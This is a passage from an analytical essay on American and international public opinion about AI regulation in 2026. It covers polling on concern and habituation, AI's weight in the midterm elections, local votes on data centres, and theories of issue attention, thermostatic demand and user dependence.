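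China's first place is also doubtful. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, and Lundgren and Tallberg think this reflects how people there use rating scales. So they also had respondents choose between pairs of proposals, some intended to protect people from harm and others to promote innovation. Across all seven countries, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. The preference was strong in Britain, Germany and the United States, but in China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

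Both international studies used opt-in online panels, which probably miss many people who seldom go online. About 39% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents failed an attention check (53% in India), but excluding them hardly changed the results.

Americans may not be typical. English and colleagues found that the United States and Britain were the most negative about AI of the countries they studied. Pessimism about jobs is more widespread. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a mixture of concern and excitement across 37 countries. Steady concern in the United States therefore doesn't guarantee steady concern elsewhere, particularly where people started out more enthusiastic.

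### Could rising alarm hide habituation?

Concern could stay level while people were getting used to AI, if bad news kept pushing it up. The change that a poll records would then be the difference between two larger effects:

change in concern = increase caused by news − decrease caused by habituation

The news about AI in 2026 was alarming. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes growing concern that powerful AI models could escape human control, and calls from leaders of AI companies for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Between 2025 and 2026, Gallup recorded an 8-point rise in the share of people who think AI does more harm than good. The same rise would result if the news added 8 points and habituation had no effect, or if the news added 15 points and habituation took away 7.

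Stable totals can hide large shifts within each party. In the Rutgers surveys, overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46% between late 2024 and summer 2026, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar reversal in confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans, while the overall share rose by only 5 points. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between those surveys, so the reversal probably had more to do with politics than with experience of AI.

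Comparing users with non-users is one way to look for hidden habituation. Alarming news reaches both groups, but repeated use should dull only users' reactions. If habituation were occurring, demand for regulation should therefore have risen more slowly among heavy users than among non-users. In the Annenberg surveys, it rose by 3 points among heavy users and 4 among non-users. Treating the two surveys as separate samples gives this difference a margin of error of around 14 points, so even a substantial habituation effect could have gone undetected.

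The data centre question gives a clearer result because opposition grew so much. Heavy users reacted as strongly as non-users, so months or years of using AI hadn't made them indifferent to a new complaint about it. They may still have got used to other things, such as the risk of bad advice from a chatbot.

Many young adults have used chatbots since they were at school or university, so if getting used to AI removed concern, one would expect to see it first in them. In Pew's February survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports that young adults' concern is rising. However, young people have more of their working lives ahead of them, and fear for their jobs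 could outweigh any loss of concern about other risks.

The public as a whole doesn't seem to be growing numb to AI. According to Rutgers, the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% between late 2024 and summer 2026, while the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%. However, people could be angry at AI companies and still pay little attention to the tools they use every day.

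The best evidence for hidden habituation comes from Gallup's polls between 2023 and 2025, when fewer people came to see AI as harmful and more trusted businesses to use it. Pew's measure of concern fell by only 2 points in those years, so the size of the fall may depend on the question asked. If people had started to get used to AI, the rebound in 2026 shows that alarm could still bring their concern back. The rebound might have been dishabituation, but people had also heard about new dangers and had good reason to revise their opinions.

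## Could people keep wanting regulation but stop pressing for it?

About two thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, as do most heavy users of it, but legislators mainly notice voters who rank an issue highly or act on it. Pressure on legislators could therefore fade even if support for regulation in polls stayed the same. In 2026, however, AI became a higher priority for the US public, although it started from almost nothing and is still a low priority.

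### How much AI mattered to voters

Navigator Research asks Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. 7% picked AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. No other issue on the list grew as much during the year. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but still far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

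When people pick five issues, the fifth may have no effect on their vote. The November 2026 midterm elections allow a stricter test, although the results depend heavily on the question asked. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares several surveys of voters, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports another by the Republican polling firm Cygnal.

| What people said in October or November 2026 | Pollster | Share |
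|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI more | Navigator | 66% |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote | NBC exit poll | 56% |
| AI is one of the five issues Washington should focus on | Navigator | 21% |
| Data centres were the most important issue in my vote | TrueDot | 3% |
| AI is what drove my vote | Cygnal | 1% |

An experiment by TrueDot explains much of the gap between the 56% and the 3%. TrueDot asked a random half of its 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. Many people will say an issue influenced them if the question assumes that it did. In the NBC exit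 poll, 90% also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and might have preferred a low number. That shouldn't affect the comparison between the two random halves, and the 3% has some independent support. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that an NBC poll in October also found that 3% considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, and adds that the figure would have been about zero in 2024.

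### How a majority can fail to produce pressure

Politicians lose few votes by ignoring a majority whose members vote based on other issues. Suppose, as in Navigator's poll, that 66% of voters want more regulation of AI and 12% want less. If 2% of the first group and 15% of the second would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs regulation gains 1.3% of the electorate (0.66 × 2%) and loses 1.8% (0.12 × 15%). The switching rates are invented, but they show how a candidate could sensibly side with the 12%.

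Many Americans behaved like the 66% in this example. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still predominantly voted for Republican candidates, although the party's members of Congress are on average much friendlier to data centres than Democrats are.

Voters also struggle to press for something if neither party seems likely to provide it. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, and Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that people want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do so. However, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a September survey of likely voters, found a significant advantage for the Democrats. If that advantage lasts, people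 who want rules on AI will have a clearer way to vote for those rules.

Meanwhile, the companies press hard. Crypto and AI companies together spent $250 million on the midterms, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The two industries' super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. But most of the races they spent in were for safe seats, and the winners of those seats will still vote on AI bills.

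Some commentators took the midterm results as a verdict on AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it appeared had records the magazine rated as favourable to AI. That means little without knowing what share of the Republicans who kept their seats also had favourable records, and Republicans did badly in general that night. Reason, however, reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, so that the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been the most likely to run such ads.

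### What happened when voters got a direct say

In 47 local votes on data centres, people didn't have to choose between AI and the cost of living, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to challenge the city council's decision to rezone about 546 acres for data centres. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% still voted to overturn the rezoning.

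A local ballot measure gives people who feel resigned an easy and effective way to exert control, so resignation may partly explain why the public was quiet earlier. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves. In the webinar that Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry because the world seemed to be "less and less in their control".

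These votes don't show public pressure for AI safety rules. When TrueDot asked respondents what worried them about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills and 15% named harms from AI. The wording of the measures also mattered. The restrictive side averaged 81% where the ballot simply asked whether people wanted data centres, but 51% in the five places where it proposed only a procedure, such as a public vote on large developments. Most proposals for overseeing AI are procedures, such as testing models before release or reporting incidents, and it may be similarly hard to get people excited about them. Five small local votes are weak evidence for that, and one of them, in Harwood, North Dakota, lowered the average by 6 points.

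Legislators may still feel more pressure than polls of the whole public suggest, because people who vote are more likely to support regulation. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) used official records to check whether 2,840 registered voters had voted. Among those who had missed the 2024 general election, 50% supported significant government regulation of AI, compared with 59% of those who had voted in it and 71% of those who had voted in a primary. Members of Congress in safe seats have most to fear from primary voters. But the survey doesn't show that any of these voters would choose a candidate based on AI policy.

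### Attention that rises and falls

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts worry about a problem but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event alarms people, and they expect a quick solution. Next they learn what a solution would cost, and that many people benefit from whatever causes the problem. Interest then declines and stays low for a long time, with brief revivals.

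Downs wrote that interest declines because some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by thinking about the problem, and others get bored. Discouragement resembles resignation and boredom resembles habituation, so the cycle partly describes the combined effect of individual reactions. But unlike habituation, the cycle is also caused by competition between problems. By the time people tire of one problem, another is usually entering its alarming stage. Someone who has never used a chatbot could lose interest in AI because a war has started.

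Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people, and have stopped being exciting. AI agents could come to fit that description. The more people rely on them, the more people benefit from the arrangement that causes the harm, and small failures won't hold anyone's attention for long. The theory therefore predicts that attention will fall after each scandal even if nobody comes to think agents are safer. It also allows for lasting effects, because agencies and laws created at the height of alarm tend to last after attention fades.

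So far the American figures show only the rise. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that anxiety about AI had reached a record level by September. Navigator's question will be a good test in 2027, when no national campaign will keep AI in the news. Habituation should lower the 21% mostly among users, so if it falls about equally among users and non-users, competition from other issues is the more likely cause.

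### Did AI incidents change opinion?

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was the largest shock so far, and the jump in concern that followed it in Pew's surveys has lasted. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found a similar change in Switzerland, where people became less accepting of AI and more insistent on human control between surveys in 2022 and 2023, even as AI became more common. The paper suggests that news about biased and invented answers from AI contributed, but two surveys a year apart can't separate the effect of that news from everything else that happened in between.

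People can stay concerned about AI without continuing to pay attention to it. In December 2025, after three years of high concern in Pew's surveys, only 7% of Americans put AI among their top five issues, despite that year's incidents. One of the best known was a lawsuit that a California teenager's parents filed against OpenAI in August over his suicide.

Laws can still pass when most voters are focused on other issues, such as grocery prices, because a bereaved parent and a willing legislator can exert a lot of pressure. In October 2025, California required companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, had campaigned for the bill.

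The rise in 2026 is harder to trace to particular events. The share of people choosing AI in Navigator's question nearly doubled between August and October. The alarming news of those weeks, the campaign arguments about data centres, or both could have caused the increase. Support for regulation changed much less than the priority people gave to AI. In the Rasmussen Reports surveys, the share of likely voters who wanted government to regulate AI went from 61% in March to 64% in September, a difference small enough to be chance.

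These polls can't show how long the effect of one incident lasts, because none of the pollsters asked the same question just before an incident, just after it, and again over the following weeks. A pollster could find out by interviewing a few hundred new people every day, asking them an open question about the country's problems, and recording whether each person uses AI. A spike in concern that faded at the same speed among users and non-users would fit Downs's cycle. A smaller spike after each new incident of the same kind, among heavy users only, would be much better evidence of habituation than anything available now.

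### Demand that falls because government acted

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien set out the thermostatic model in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), which studied what Americans wanted their government to spend. In its simplest form, the model is

*R* = *P*\* − *P*

where *P*\* is the amount of a policy that people want, *P* is the amount they have, and *R* is how much more they ask for. In 1980 more than half of Americans said the country spent too little on defence. After a large increase in military spending, only about a quarter said so in 1983. They hadn't necessarily become less worried about the Soviet Union, since a higher *P* lowers *R* even if *P*\* stays the same.

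A thermostatic fall in demand requires people to notice what government does, whereas habituation means that they notice less. A thermostatic fall should also reverse if a legislature repeals a strict AI law, but people who had merely stopped paying attention would be unlikely to notice the repeal. This kind of fall is usually harmless, because it happens when people have got at least some of what they wanted.

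The harmless version depends on people knowing what government has done. Most voters don't read statutes, so they go by their impression of *P*. Suppose people want 8 units of AI regulation and believe they have 3, so they ask for 5 more. If an announcement makes them believe they now have 5, they will ask for only 3 more, even if no company has to change what it does.

Voluntary commitments could easily lead people to stop pressing for regulation they still want. In September 2026, several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Someone who reads only the headlines may mistake these commitments for regulation.

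It may also be close to what many people want. When Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, 43% chose the companies that develop it, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party. But in Navigator's October poll, only 21% included AI companies among the three bodies they would most trust to *regulate* AI, while 48% included independent experts. Outside auditors might satisfy those who trust independent experts, particularly if people assume the auditors are more independent than they turn out to be.

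Demand did not visibly drop right after the signing. Navigator's October results, dated October 5, six days after the accord, show 66% wanting more regulation and AI as a higher priority than in September. This is a weak test, because few people may have heard of the accord by then. The public had also heard the president argue against slowing AI down, and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. Under the thermostatic model, people who think government is doing nothing about a quickly advancing technology should ask for more regulation, which might explain part of the rise in 2026.

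Some European evidence suggests that people do judge policy this way. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's opinion of whether the European Union's rules were appropriate was among the strongest predictors of whether they supported legal requirements for AI. This is a correlation, so it can't establish that the opinion of existing rules came first.

An experiment could test whether the safety accord between AI companies and the White House lowers demand for regulation. Researchers would tell one random group nothing, tell a second about the accord, and tell a third about the accord and that it was voluntary. They would then ask everyone whether government should do more. If demand fell in the second group but not in the third, the drop would come from people assuming the accord was binding.

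In this model, dependence on agents can raise or lower demand. As agents take on more important work, people may want more rules, so *P*\* rises. If *P* rises faster, demand falls. The risky case is when companies make a new promise each time the public becomes alarmed, and each promise lowers demand before a law can pass.

### Users who defend the service

*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020), a paper on platform power, argues that customers who have a stake in a service may side with the company against a regulator, as Ruth might. This differs from habituation, which makes people speak up less, because these customers speak up more in support of the company.

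Uber used this tactic in New York in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the number of ride-hailing cars. The company added a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed users the long waits that it said the limit would cause and invited them to email the city. The mayor shelved the plan within days. But in 2018 New York adopted a cap. Traffic had got worse by then, and several taxi drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves. More people were using Uber than in 2015, so dependence on the service didn't protect it indefinitely. That fits Culpepper and Thelen's argument that allegiance to a platform weakens when events make people think as citizens.

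TikTok tried something similar and failed. In March 2024 it sent many of its American users a message urging them to call Congress about a bill that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Congressional offices received a flood of calls, which some members took as proof that the app could manipulate Americans. A House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day, and it became law in April.

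Public support for a TikTok ban nonetheless fell in Pew's surveys, from 50% in March 2023 to 38% that autumn and 32% in the summer of 2024. It was 34% in early 2025. Users defending an app they love can explain only a small part of this drop, though that is a common explanation. The share of adults who used TikTok rose by just a few points in those years, and most existing users had never wanted a ban, so much of the drop must have come from people who didn't use the app.

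The other two mechanisms fit about as well. Pew's first survey took place the week TikTok's chief executive testified before Congress, when attention was probably near a peak, and most of the decline came in the next six months. The summer 2024 survey followed the new law, so some people may have thought Congress had done enough. Trump also turned against a ban in 2024, which could have influenced Republicans. Although the law had passed with large majorities, the government hesitated to take away a popular service. The app went dark for less than a day in January 2025, and Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcement.

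People can become attached to an AI system in the same way. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found warm, with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite petitions, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that could have been several hundred thousand people. A group that large could complain loudly to legislators if a law, rather than the company, had taken GPT-4o away.

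AI companies aren't yet well placed to call on their users for support. In July 2026, Navigator Research found that 65% of people in competitive congressional districts had an unfavourable view of AI companies, and 23% had a favourable one. Users didn't defend data centres either. Mills reports that when a pollster told focus groups that data centres help run services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some participants replied that those services already worked fine. Uber's users could see the longer wait on their screens, but chatbot users don't lose service when a town rejects a data centre.

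This mechanism predicts that as agents become harder to do without, opposition will grow to rules that visibly interrupt users, but much less to rules they never see. The history of cars suggests the same. A survey experiment could test this by describing the same safety rule to everyone and telling a random half that their agent would be unavailable for a week while the company complied. If the interruption turned heavy users against the rule without changing their estimate of the danger, the cause would be their stake in the service, since habituation gives no reason for the interruption to matter.

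### When dependence makes people want more rules

People depend on electricity far more than on any app, and they still want power companies regulated. Wisconsin and New York set up state commissions to regulate electricity companies in 1907, and most other states followed. Households can't easily switch to another grid, so they want someone to control the price and keep the supply reliable. In the recent local votes on data centres, many voters wanted restrictions because they depended on electricity and feared that it would become more expensive.

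Banks are a similar case. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and many depositors lost their savings, which they had nowhere else safe to keep. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, although leading bankers objected and President Roosevelt had doubts. Bank customers want their bank to survive, but they also want rules that stop it from taking reckless risks with their money.

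These examples don't guarantee that AI will follow the same path. Electricity companies asked for state regulation, partly because they feared cities would take them over, so the commissions weren't purely a response to public demand. Banking rules came after a disaster, and Congress loosened many of them in calmer decades. Dependence seems to produce demand for rules when customers have no alternative and the company can raise its price, fail or cut them off. Uber's customers in 2015 had a cheap new service that the government threatened to limit, so they saw the government as the danger.

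Ruth could come to oppose regulation or to want more of it. While her agent is cheap and works well, she will resent a law that slows it down. If the company doubled its fee after she had let her clerk go, or if an outage left her without stock for a week, she might want the state to regulate it like a utility. The protests over GPT-4o were somewhat similar, since users were objecting to a company's power to withdraw something they relied on.

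But the rules dependent customers want are mostly about price, reliability and access. A voter who demands that her AI agent never go offline may be no more interested in testing whether the model behind it could help someone build a weapon, and she may oppose letting a regulator switch it off. Dependence could thus increase the pressure on AI companies without adding much support for the kind of oversight the worried writers have in mind.
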